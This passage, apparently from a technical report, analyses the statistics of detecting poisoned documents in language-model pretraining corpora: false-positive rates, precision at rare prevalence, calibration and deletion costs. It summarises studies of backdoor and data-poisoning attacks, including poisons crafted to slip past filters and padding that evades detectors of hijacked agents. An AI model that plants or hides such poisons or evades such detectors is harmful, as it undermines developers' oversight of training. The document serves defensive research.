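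A detector can also be useful despite a lower AUROC. Suppose one scores 90% of poisons above every legitimate document but ranks the other 10% no better than chance. Its AUROC is 0.95, because the 90% contribute 0.9 to the area and the other 10% contribute half of the remaining 0.1. In the running example, it could flag 900 poisons with no false flags, but a developer choosing by AUROC would still pick the first detector.

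For this reason, some researchers report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *WaveDetect* (2026), a study of software that recognises machine-written text, uses 0.1% and warns that AUROC can hide poor performance at low false-positive rates. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tests a method for detecting inputs that contain a trigger, uses 5%. Recall at a fixed rate is more informative than AUROC alone, but among a billion legitimate documents, a rate of 0.1% would still produce 1 million false flags, and 5% would produce 50 million.

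### Unusual legitimate documents

The normal model is optimistic if legitimate documents have a heavy tail, with extreme scores more common than a normal curve with the same spread as the poisons' would predict. Gneiting and Vogel's formulas for normal distributions with different spreads make the effect easy to calculate. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.99, the first with equal spreads for the two groups, as before, and the second with legitimate scores spread 1.5 times as widely as poison scores.

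The two detectors perform similarly in an ordinary test, where at 90% recall the first has a false-positive rate of 2.2% and the second 2.6%. At a false-positive rate of one in a million, the first catches 7% of poisons and the second only 0.17%. In the running example, the second detector would catch fewer than two poisons while falsely flagging 1,000 documents. Raising its threshold further doesn't help, because its highest scores belong almost entirely to legitimate documents. Its precision never exceeds about 0.17%.

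Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, shows more generally that precision at the most extreme thresholds can approach any value between 0 and 1, depending on prevalence and on which group's scores thin out faster. The tails can therefore also help a developer. If the scores of poisoned documents were spread 1.5 times as widely as those of legitimate ones, a detector with the same AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 35% of poisoned documents at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

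There is reason, though, to expect strange legitimate documents in web text. Caswell and colleagues found that half of the text their program had labelled as Oromo, a language of East Africa, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times. The letter sequences in that word are common in Oromo, so repeating it raised the program's score for Oromo. About 91% of the text labelled as Varhadi, an Indian language, came from garbled PDF files. Such pages are a tiny part of the web, but they were numerous enough to swamp the pages the researchers wanted.

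Poison screening could run into the same difficulty. Suppose one legitimate document in 100,000 has the same distribution of scores as the poisons, perhaps because it is garbled and the detector looks for gibberish. A billion documents would contain about 10,000 such lookalikes. Changing the threshold affects both groups equally, so a threshold that catches 90% of the poisons also flags about 9,000 lookalikes. Precision then can't exceed about 9%, even if the detector flags no other legitimate documents. It can reach 50% only if lookalikes are no more common than the poisons, which make up one in a million documents.

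If the detector separated all other documents perfectly, the lookalikes would lower its AUROC only from 1 to about 0.999995. A small test set would probably contain no lookalikes, which makes it hard to establish real detectors' false-positive rates.

### Why recall matters less for precision

Recall and the false-positive rate affect precision only through their ratio (the likelihood ratio), so doubling recall would help as much as halving the false-positive rate. But recall can't exceed 100%, so raising it from 90% can improve the likelihood ratio by at most a factor of 1.11, or 0.15 bits. The false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten, a thousand or more, and each tenfold cut adds 3.3 bits.

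Losing recall also has a limited effect on precision. In the running example, if a detector at the 50% precision target lost half its recall, it would flag 450 poisoned documents and the same 900 clean ones, so its precision would still be 33%.

Huang and colleagues compared two price detectors in a simulation where 2% of the two-minute time windows contained a real event. The first flagged a window if the price moved by more than ten times its usual variation over one second. The second flagged a window if the price moved by more than three times its usual variation over two minutes. Random price movements accumulate, so the usual variation over two minutes is about eleven times that over one second, which made the second threshold about three times as high as the first. The first detector flagged 36% of windows without an event and had a precision of 5.3%, while the second flagged 0.27%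 and had a precision of 88.2%. These figures imply that both caught about 99% of the real events, so nearly all the difference in precision came from false positives.

Developers often raise recall by lowering the threshold, which can reduce precision. For the normal-score detector with an AUROC of 0.99, raising recall from 90% to 95% increases the number of legitimate documents flagged from 22 million to 50 million. The detector catches 50 more poisoned documents, but the share of flagged documents that are poisoned falls by about half.

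### Why a precision target is not enough

A screen that meets its precision target can still fail if its recall is too low. The same normal-score detector, set to 50% precision, would catch only ten of the 1,000 poisoned documents and leave 990, almost four times the 250 that implanted the gibberish backdoor in Souly's experiments. A different detector with 90% recall and 1% precision would leave 100, the number that failed to implant the backdoor in those experiments. It would protect the model better, even though 99 of every 100 documents it flagged would be clean.

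The detector's 89,100 false flags would be about 0.009% of the corpus. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the developer does with flagged documents and how valuable the lost ones are.

The documents that pass the screen also need a separate check. Axelsson described what he called the base-rate fallacy in reverse, in which the absence of an alarm is almost always correct because intrusions are rare. In the running example, a document that passes a detector with 90% recall has about a one in ten million chance of being poisoned. Without screening, the chance would still be only one in a million. Both probabilities are small, but the model trains on the whole corpus, where the difference between them amounts to 900 poisoned documents.

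## Testing whether a detector reaches that rate

A developer can measure a detector's false-positive rate on the corpus itself, without knowing which documents are poisons. Poisons are so rare that nearly every flag in a random sample is false, so the flagged share of the sample is close to the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate is nearly as low as the prevalence of poisons, someone has to read the flagged documents to see which flags are false. The developer has to measure recall separately, because a random sample contains too few poisons.

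### Counting flags without labels

The developer draws documents at random from the pool to be screened, runs the detector at its chosen threshold and counts the flags. Some come from poisons and the rest from legitimate documents:

flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

In the running example, the first term is 0.9 flags per million documents, whatever the false-positive rate. The table shows that this term matters little until the detector becomes very accurate.

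| True false-positive rate | Flags per million documents | Share of flags that are poisons |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,001 | 0.009% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.9 | 8% |
| 9 in 10 million | 1.8 | 50% |

A developer who does not know how many poisoned documents the corpus holds can still put an upper limit on the detector's false-positive rate by counting every flag in a random sample as false. If the detector flags 1% of the sample, its false-positive rate is about 1% at most, and at any plausible prevalence it is very close to 1%.

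Statisticians used the same reasoning during the Covid-19 pandemic. Antivirus' *Claim 91 of Covid cases are false positives This is a Casedemic* quotes the UK's Office for National Statistics, which found 159 positive results among 208,730 samples in six weeks of its infection survey. Even if every positive had been wrong, the false-positive rate would have been only 0.08%. But the count was not enough to tell how many of the positives were real. In the *Spectator*, the medical researcher Carl Heneghan quotes a study's calculation that, in an earlier part of the survey, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced about as many positives as were found even if the virus had not been circulating.

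The sample has to come from the pipeline stage where screening happens, and from across the whole pool. Pages from one website often share a template, so a developer who tests a few whole files may see hundreds of related flags or none.

A developer who runs the detector on the entire corpus can count the flags exactly. The count also puts an upper limit on precision, because if the corpus holds at most 1,000 poisoned documents, at most 1,000 flags can be correct.

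### How large the sample must be

A detector that flags none of n legitimate documents may still have a false-positive rate above zero. By the rule of three, that rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate is f, the chance of no flags is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−nf) when f is small. This chance falls to 5% when nf equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3.

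Showing that a detector's false positive rate is below one in a million takes 3 million legitimate documents with no flags. In the running example, 50% precision requires a rate of 9 in 10 million, which takes 3.3 million documents to show, and 90% precision requires 1 in 10 million, which takes 30 million. Any false flags increase the sample needed. For a limit of one in a million, the sample must be about 4.7 million documents if one is falsely flagged and 10.5 million if five are.

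A detector can meet the target and still fail the test. One that wrongly flags one document in 2 million, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million documents without a false flag. A developer should therefore plan for a larger sample than the minimum. The final test should also use new documents, because a developer who tries many detectors on the same sample and keeps one with no flags may have chosen a detector that passed by luck.

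Labels become necessary at this scale. A random sample of 3 million documents from the running example contains three poisoned documents on average, and a detector with 90% recall will usually flag two or three of them. Someone must read the flagged documents to separate the poisoned ones from the false flags, but the millions that passed don't need labels. If the reader can't decide whether a flagged document is poisoned, counting it as legitimate keeps the limit valid.

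A sample this large can also include the lookalikes that small test sets miss. If one document in 100,000 is a lookalike, a sample of 3 million will contain about 30.

### Measuring recall with planted poisons

To measure recall, the developer writes test poisons, passes them through the same text extraction and filtering as real pages, and counts how many the detector flags. The test poisons must stay out of the training data. If the detector catches 90 of 100, its recall on poisons of that kind is between about 82% and 95%, with 95% confidence. Catching 900 of 1,000 narrows the range to 88–92%. The rule of three applies to misses as well, so a detector that catches all of 300 test poisons has a recall of at least 99% on that kind, also with 95% confidence.

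In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two filters on training examples that contained the odd trigger word "BadMagick". One compared word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other asked a language model to review the examples. Both caught every poisoned example, but this result does not extend to poisons written differently.

The researchers then built a subtler poison. They instructed a language model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to ordinary requests. Next, they removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target or that a second language model rated even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers, such as a sentence rewritten in the passive or a temperature converted to Fahrenheit, looked harmless. Other models trained on these answers still picked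 up the preference.

Neither filter caught more than 6% of these poisoned examples, even in versions that used detailed knowledge of the attack. After the researchers removed a random tenth of the poisoned data, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in 64% of test answers. When a language model with a full description of the attack filtered the data instead, the figure was 66%.

The experiment is limited as evidence about web-scale screening for two reasons. The researchers had already used the same reviewing model to clean the poisoned answers, which partly explains why it later failed to detect them. The attack's strength also depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, and most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, so the attack may have no effect at one document in a million. The experiment still shows that a detector can have perfect recall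 on one kind of poison and almost none on another.

A detector may rank clean documents as more suspicious than poisoned ones. One common filter flags text with high perplexity, which should catch gibberish. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter on three sets of poisoned benchmark questions, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The filter caught 2.8% of the poisons in one set and none in the other two. Its AUROC was 0.41, 0.10 and 0.08, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the poisoned questions tended to be more predictable than the clean ones. The filter would probably have done very well on a recall test that used only gibberish.

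### Choosing the threshold with conformal p-values

Some methods use a sample of legitimate documents to set the threshold as well as to test it. The developer sets aside n legitimate documents, called the calibration set, and runs the detector on them. Each new document then gets a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual its score would be for a legitimate document:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration documents that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

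If four of 999,999 calibration documents score at least as high as a new document, the new document's p-value is 5 in a million. If the new document is legitimate and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The chance that its p-value is one in a million or lower is therefore at most one in a million. This holds for any distribution of scores, so the developer does not need the bell curves assumed earlier.

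The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses these p-values to control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. It has four steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable false-discovery rate, q.
2. Sort the p-values of all m documents from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most q × k/m.
4. Flag the k documents with the smallest p-values. If no k qualifies, flag nothing.

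At a cutoff of q × k/m, about q × k of the m documents fall below the cutoff by chance alone, which is a share q of the k flagged documents.

A detector that catches 900 poisons at 50% precision flags 1,800 documents. If it screens a billion, the flagged documents' p-values must be no higher than 0.5 × 1,800/1,000,000,000, or 9 in 10 million, the same as the false-positive rate worked out earlier. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration documents is 1/(1 + n), so the detector needs about 1.1 million of them. Flagging only 900 documents at the same precision, which would catch about 450 poisons, lowers the cutoff to 4.5 in 10 million and takes over 2.2 million calibration documents. Flagging 1,000 documents with only 10% false takes 10 million.

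A smaller calibration set can produce badly misleading results. Suppose it has 100,000 documents and the detector scores all 1,000 poisons above every legitimate document. The smallest possible p-value is about one in 100,000, so the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 20,000 documents have that p-value. In roughly four out of five random draws of the calibration set, too few do, and the procedure flags nothing. In the rest, the highest calibration scores happen to be low, and the procedure flags at least 20,000 documents, at least 95% of which are legitimate. The false share still averages only about 20% over all draws, well within the limit of 50%, because it counts as zero whenever nothing is flagged.

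Every p-value depends on the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that when the calibration scores are low by chance, the p-values of all new documents tend to be too small. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit still holds on average over calibration sets, but a developer has only one set, and the false-discovery rate for that set can exceed the limit. In simulations, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) found that ordinary conformal p-values kept the false-discovery rate down for a given calibration set only when that set was very large. An adjusted version kept it down for at least 90% of simulated users.

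The calibration documents must also be legitimate. A random 2.2 million documents from the running example would include about two poisons, which a good detector would score near the top. Their high scores would raise the p-values of many other poisons above the cutoff. The developer therefore has to read the highest-scoring calibration documents and remove any poisons.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a different problem, which was to tell from a language model which documents it had seen in training. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, after inserting thousands of chosen documents. Their main score had an AUROC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. With 3,865 calibration documents and a false-discovery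 limit of 5%, the procedure identified none of the inserted documents, even when they made up half of the pool.

The same study shows why calibration documents should resemble the ones under test. For one of its scores, the standard normal cutoff should have flagged 1% of the documents the model had not seen, but it flagged 48% because inserting related documents had also changed the model's scores for unseen ones. Thresholds also differed by subject. A single threshold for all sources had to be high enough for scientific papers, and setting one for each source raised the share of inserted documents caught from 3.8% to 16.5%.

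An attacker may also interfere with the procedure. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) showed in simulations that an adversary who can make only limited changes to the data can disrupt the procedure's control of false discoveries, including when it uses conformal p-values. The simulations had 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, so they do not show how much an attacker would have to change in web-scale data.

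### Why benchmark results can mislead

A benchmark with many positive examples may barely test the false-positive rate. The price detector that Huang and colleagues tested could not make a false detection on the Federal Reserve dates, because every one of them had an announcement. On first Fridays, 9% of its detections were false, and on the mid-month dates, 82% were.

The false-positive rate was high all along. The detector flagged 11 of the 36 first Fridays without an announcement (31%) and 487 of the roughly 1,400 such dates in the mid-month set (35%). A scaling mistake had made the threshold much too easy to cross. The problem was hard to see on first Fridays because precision there was 91%, but anyone could have noticed it by dividing the false detections by the number of dates without an announcement.

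Security benchmarks for AI agents have the same weakness. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads, and some detectors look for signs of hijacking in the record of the agent's actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of sessions, and no evaluation varied that share.

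The researchers then tested several detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, with 77% recall and a 19% false-positive rate. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. At one in a million, about one alert in 250,000 would be correct.

Precision also depended on which legitimate sessions the test included. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary ones but 39% of those designed to be hard to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 11.7% with only ordinary sessions and 3.9% with only hard ones. Similarly, a poison detector could show higher precision if the unpoisoned documents in its test were encyclopedia articles than if they were forum spam, garbled tables and machine-translated shop pages.

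Another detector, which used the words in the whole record, had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of 825 legitimate sessions. By the rule of three, this shows only that its false-positive rate is below about 0.4%, which would still allow 4 million false flags among a billion documents. The detector had also learned artifacts of the benchmark. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and only 5% of hijacked ones, because the program that generated the data used different templates for each. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.52, little better than chance.

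Recall was equally fragile. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attackers' text, the first detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent, so some of the text the detector missed may no longer have worked as an attack.

### Error rates of published poison detectors

The best recall in recent tests was on images paired with captions. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs whose image resembles one group of examples while the caption resembles another, and for phrases that recur among such pairs. Across 19 attacks, their method removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones.

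Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested text filters on 100 poisons mixed with 5,040 ordinary maths examples. The poisons taught a model to reveal questions that other people had contributed to its training data. The best filter, an anomaly detector applied only to the answers, had 38.8% recall and 36.9% precision, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.3%. Five of the nine anomaly-detection setups found no poisons. A language-model judge had 1.7% precision, slightly worse than choosing examples at random.

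The table compares these results with those of TRACE, a detector for the databases that chatbots search, and those of the filters described above. In the running example, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of about a million for a flagged document to be as likely poisoned as clean.

| Study | What the detector judged | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Li and colleagues | Images with captions | 98.4% | 5.4% | 18 |
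| *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* | Sets of five retrieved documents | 88% | 13% | 7 |
| Furukawa and Oprea, best filter | Answers to maths questions | 39% | about 1.3% | about 30 |
| Draganov and colleagues, word frequency | Short requests and answers | 4–5% | 3.6% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Draganov and colleagues, language-model review | Short requests and answers | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% | below 0.2 |
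| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, perplexity | Benchmark questions | 0–2.8% | up to 5% | about 0.6 or less |

The figures for short requests and answers come from the versions of the filters that use no knowledge of the attack. A ratio below 1 means a flagged example is less likely to be poisoned than one chosen at random.

The highest ratio, about 30, is more than 30,000 times smaller than required, a shortfall of 15 bits. At one poison in a million documents, a detector with that ratio would be right about once in 34,000 flags. The researchers also helped the maths filter by setting it to flag 2% of examples, roughly the true share of poisons, which no corpus builder would know.

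Some results in these studies look much better, but the tests were too small to show that they would hold at scale. The word-frequency filter caught every "BadMagick" example with a reported false-positive rate of 0.0%. Because that figure is rounded to one decimal place, the measured rate could have been almost 0.05%, or nearly 500,000 false flags in a billion documents. In another experiment, Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a description of a coded attack and the key to its code. The model removed all 1,035 coded examples and none of 1,035 ordinary ones. By the rule of three, that result only puts the false-positive rate below about 0.3%.

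None of these error rates applies directly to pretraining text. TraceGuard relies heavily on mismatches between images and captions, which plain web pages do not have. It also ranks examples against the rest of the corpus, so its results depend on what else the corpus contains. On four corpora with no poisons, it removed between 5% and 20% of the data. The highest figure came from a mixture of sources, and web corpora are also mixtures. One source lost 41% of its examples when screened as part of that mixture, but only 5% when screened alone.

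TraceGuard's recall also changed with the share of poisoned documents. In the main experiment, it caught all the poisons of one attack. When Li and colleagues later varied the poisoned share in resampled corpora, it caught none of that attack's poisons at the four shares they tested below 5%, even though it removed 10% of each corpus. High average recall did not always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of another attack's poisons, but that attack still succeeded 94% of the time.

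TRACE judges the set of documents a search returns for one question by looking for words that recur across the set and strongly influence the chatbot's answer. Pretraining documents come with no question or search results. TRACE can also flag honest sources because they agree. Its false-positive rate was 7.7% at stricter settings than in the table, but 39% at the table's settings on 17 sets of legitimate documents chosen because several supported the same correct answer.

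The maths and instruction datasets are closer to pretraining data because they are text, but they are small and uniform. Training a filter on 5,000 maths answers does not expose it to the range of languages, formats and damaged pages in a web crawl. That variety could greatly raise the false-positive rate. It could also make some crude poisons easier to find, since the maths poisons looked like all the other maths questions.

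No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured a poison detector's false-positive rate on a real pretraining corpus. Graf and colleagues used real web pages, but they measured how many planted comments survived ordinary filtering. Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary quality filters, using faulty code and three published sets of poisons, which included product reviews with a rare trigger word and examples that attack code-writing models. The filters kept the published poisons at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for matching clean text. One widely used quality classifier scored 42.6% of deliberately faulty text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl.

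A first measurement on pretraining text could use only 10,000 pages, drawn at random from a public corpus such as FineWeb. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 100 of them. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth of its value, and to rule the detector out for the running example without anyone reading a page.

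## What deleting flagged documents costs the corpus as a whole

Deleting every document a detector flags can do little damage to the corpus even if nearly all the flags are wrong. In the running example, a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 0.09%, but deleting everything it flags removes only 0.1% of the corpus.

### Comparison with quality filtering

Corpus builders already delete far more than that to improve quality. The *Olmo 3* team's first filters discarded about 85% of the initial documents. In *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of several filtering pipelines, a standard set of document filters cut one sample of web text from 42.4 billion tokens to 23.4 billion. The final quality classifier in the paper's own pipeline kept 27% of the tokens it received. Filters in the style of FineWeb-Edu, which rate pages for educational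 value, often keep less than 10%.

The comparison slightly understates the harm from poison screening. Quality filters delete pages that their designers expect to be poor, and models usually improve. The legitimate documents that a poison detector flags may already have passed those filters, so they are probably worth more than the average discarded page. Quality filters also remove some useful text. When Gowtham and colleagues replaced some whole-document rules with rules that delete single lines, they kept 16% more tokens. A model trained on the same amount of text from this larger pool scored 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, up from 44.2.

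How much losing a document matters also depends on what replaces it. A developer with more text than the training run can use substitutes another document, while one who is short of text has to repeat what is left. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that quality filtering appears to stop mattering as computing power grows, although the researchers still expect it to help when computing power is scarce. Pages that look worthless to one developer may therefore be worth keeping for another.

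### When a deletion is worth making

A simple rule is to weigh the mistake of deleting a legitimate document against the mistake of keeping a poisoned one. Let V be the value of a legitimate document, H the harm done by a poisoned document that stays in the corpus, and q the probability that a particular document is poisoned.

1. Deleting the document loses V if it is legitimate, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × V.
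2. Keeping it causes harm H if it is a poison, so the expected cost is q × H.
3. Deleting is cheaper when (1 − q) × V is less than q × H.
4. Rearranging gives the break-even rule, which is to delete when

q > V / (V + H)

If missing a poisoned document does as much harm as losing 1,000 legitimate ones, then H = 1,000V and the break-even probability is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The developer should then delete a document with a 0.2% chance of being poisoned, even though it is almost certainly legitimate.

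In the running example, a document starts with odds of 1 to 999,999 of being poisoned. The next table shows how strong the evidence against it must be, as a likelihood ratio, for different values of H.

| Harm of a missed poison | Delete if the probability is above | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| V | 50% | about 1 million |
| 1,000V | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 10,000V | 0.01% | about 100 |
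| 1,000,000V | 1 in a million | about 1 |

Requiring a 50% chance of poison before deleting a document makes sense only if missing a poisoned document is no worse than losing a clean one. If missing a poisoned document is 1,000 times worse, the evidence needed to delete falls from 20 bits to 10.

H is unknown, but comparing the total harm with the corpus's value gives a rough sense of scale. If every document is worth V, the whole corpus is worth a billion V. At H = 1,000V, the 1,000 poisons together do 1 million V of harm, or 0.1% of the corpus's value. If the backdoor made the whole model unusable, H would be about 1 million V, and the developer should delete any document that looked even slightly more suspicious than average.

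At H = 1,000V, deleting everything flagged by the detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate loses slightly more value than it saves. Catching 900 poisons prevents harm worth 900,000V, but deleting a million legitimate documents loses 1 million V. The deletions become worthwhile once H exceeds about 1,100V.

### The document at the threshold

That calculation treats all the flagged documents as one block, but a developer can do better by applying the rule to each document. Documents just above the threshold are usually less likely to be poisoned than those far above it, and the average precision of the whole block doesn't show this difference.

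The detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.99 shows how much this matters. Its average poison scores d = 3.29 standard deviations above its average legitimate document. For a document that scores s standard deviations above the legitimate average, the likelihood ratio is the height of the poison curve at s divided by the height of the legitimate curve:

likelihood ratio = e^(d × s − d²/2)

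This reaches 1,000 at a score of 3.74, so 3.74 is the best threshold when H = 1,000V. The table compares it with two lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Poisons caught | Legitimate documents deleted | Average precision | Net benefit if H = 1,000V |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.74 | 325 | 90,000 | 0.36% | 235,000V |
| 3.29 | 500 | 500,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2.01 | 900 | 22 million | 0.004% | −21 million V |

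At the best threshold, average precision is 0.36%, more than three times the break-even probability. A developer who looked only at the average might lower the threshold until precision fell to 0.1%. This would catch another 175 poisons but delete another 410,000 legitimate documents, or about 2,300 for each extra poison. Preventing one poison is worth only 1,000 documents, so the extra deletions would cancel the whole benefit of screening.

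Catching 90% of the poisons with this detector is worthwhile only if H is very large. A document at the lowest threshold in the table has about three chances in a million of being a poison, so deleting it makes sense only if a missed poison does more harm than losing 300,000 legitimate documents.

Deleting every document above a single threshold works only if a higher score always means a document is more likely to be poisoned. If the strangest documents in the corpus are nearly all legitimate, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, the developer should keep the highest-scoring documents and delete a band of documents below them.

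### When harm depends on how many poisons survive

The break-even rule assumes that every missed poisoned document adds the same harm, which is probably wrong for a backdoor. In Souly's experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to implant the gibberish backdoor and 250 succeeded, so removing a few from a much larger number might achieve nothing.

Suppose the backdoor works whenever at least 250 poisons remain, and a working backdoor does 10 million V of harm. Dividing this equally among the 1,000 poisons gives H = 10,000V. Using the same detector and the break-even rule, the developer then deletes 1.2 million legitimate documents and 597 poisons. The remaining 403 poisons are enough for the backdoor to work, so the deletions prevent none of the harm.

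A lower threshold that caught 800 poisons would delete 7.2 million legitimate documents, six times as many, but it would prevent the backdoor and avoid a loss of 10 million V. If the backdoor needed only 100 poisons, however, the developer would have to delete more than 22 million legitimate documents to stop it, a greater loss than the backdoor would cause.

Deleting flagged documents can also be unnecessary. If the corpus held only 200 poisoned documents and the backdoor needed 250, there would be no reason to delete anything.

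A developer who does not know how many poisons there are can still use a version of the rule. The harm from missing one poison is then the harm of the whole backdoor multiplied by the chance that the backdoor works with that poison and fails without it. That chance is highest when the number of poisons that survive screening is likely to be close to the number the backdoor needs, and it changes as the developer deletes more documents. The developer therefore has to compare whole screening plans instead of judging each document by a fixed value of H.

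### What *Deep Ignorance* measured

V is easier to study, because researchers can delete documents and see how the model changes. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for a different purpose, to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They measured success with a public set of exam questions on related but less dangerous knowledge.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained first on 500 billion tokens of English web text from about 410 million documents, then on 50 billion tokens in a final stage called annealing, which used more academic papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so the experiment measured the effect of losing certain documents rather than the effect of training on less text.

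The first filter was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on the unwanted subjects. It flagged any document containing at least two of the terms. Deleting every flagged document removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. A two-stage version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and returned some of them to the corpus, which reduced the share removed from the annealing data to 4.96%. With a stricter threshold for deletion, the two stages removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

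On a test set of labelled papers and texts derived from them, the blocklist had 98.0% recall and 58.3% precision. Adding labelled web pages barely changed recall (98.2%) but lowered precision to 44.0%. More than a third of the documents in each test set were about the unwanted subjects, so these figures are a poor guide to precision on the real corpus.

The second result implies a false-positive rate of about 69%, but many of the legitimate test documents were biology papers or web pages that the blocklist had already flagged. The blocklist flagged only 8.4% of documents in the real web corpus, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been much higher than that. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on that corpus, but they think many of the deletions were mistakes. Even the two-stage filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article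 on a basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each combination of filters. The aim is a low score on the biothreat questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The general tests are MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation).

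| Web-text filter | Annealing filter | Biothreat questions | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | General average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 39.7 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 29.9 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 30.4 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.5 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
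| Two-stage | Blocklist | 31.0 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 | 56.2 |

Using only the blocklist lowered the general average by half a point, while the other combinations raised it. These gains are uncertain because most of them come from LAMBADA, where the unfiltered model scored 47.1% in this comparison but 51.9% in another in the same paper. Using the higher score would reduce the largest gain from 1.8 points to about 0.6. On the other three tests together, the filtered models ranged from 0.8 points below the unfiltered model to 0.2 above it. Heavy deletion therefore seems to have done little harm on average, but there is no strong evidence that it helped.

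Adding a classifier as a second stage appears to have protected some general knowledge. The two models whose annealing data was filtered by the blocklist alone each lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, while those whose annealing data went through both stages lost 0.1 and 1.0. For the model that lost 0.1, the researchers also replaced deleted annealing documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly the same. These replacements may explain part of the benefit.

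Filtering also took little computation. Building and running the two-stage filter on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and using the classifier only on the annealing data took 0.61%. Generating examples to train the classifier accounted for about half of the 0.83%. The blocklist reduced the computation needed by letting more than 90% of the documents skip the classifier. A poison detector might have no such list of words to start from.

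EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of the study, wrote in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that the results had surprised the team, which came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. The results do support accepting many false positives. The blocklist, at the same removal rate, would delete 84 million documents from the running example, compared with 1 million for a poison detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate. But the study removed documents about particular subjects, and a poison detector might make its mistakes in different parts of the corpus.

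### Trading precision for recall

Later studies also deleted many legitimate documents to avoid missing unwanted ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filtered out text about AI to test whether such text affects a model's behaviour, and deliberately favoured recall over precision. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the data for a later stage, and the researchers replaced the flagged documents with random ones from the rest of the corpus. The resulting models performed about as well as the others on tests of general ability, but the researchers considered the filter too crude for building a commercial model.

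Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how far this trade can go. They tried to keep models from learning medicine by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, and varied the share filtered from 3% to 50%. They argue that even a poor classifier can work if its threshold is low enough to remove nearly all the unwanted text. The filter may also remove most of the other text, but a large enough model can still learn what it needs from the rest. In their experiments, however, heavier filtering also made the models worse across the board.

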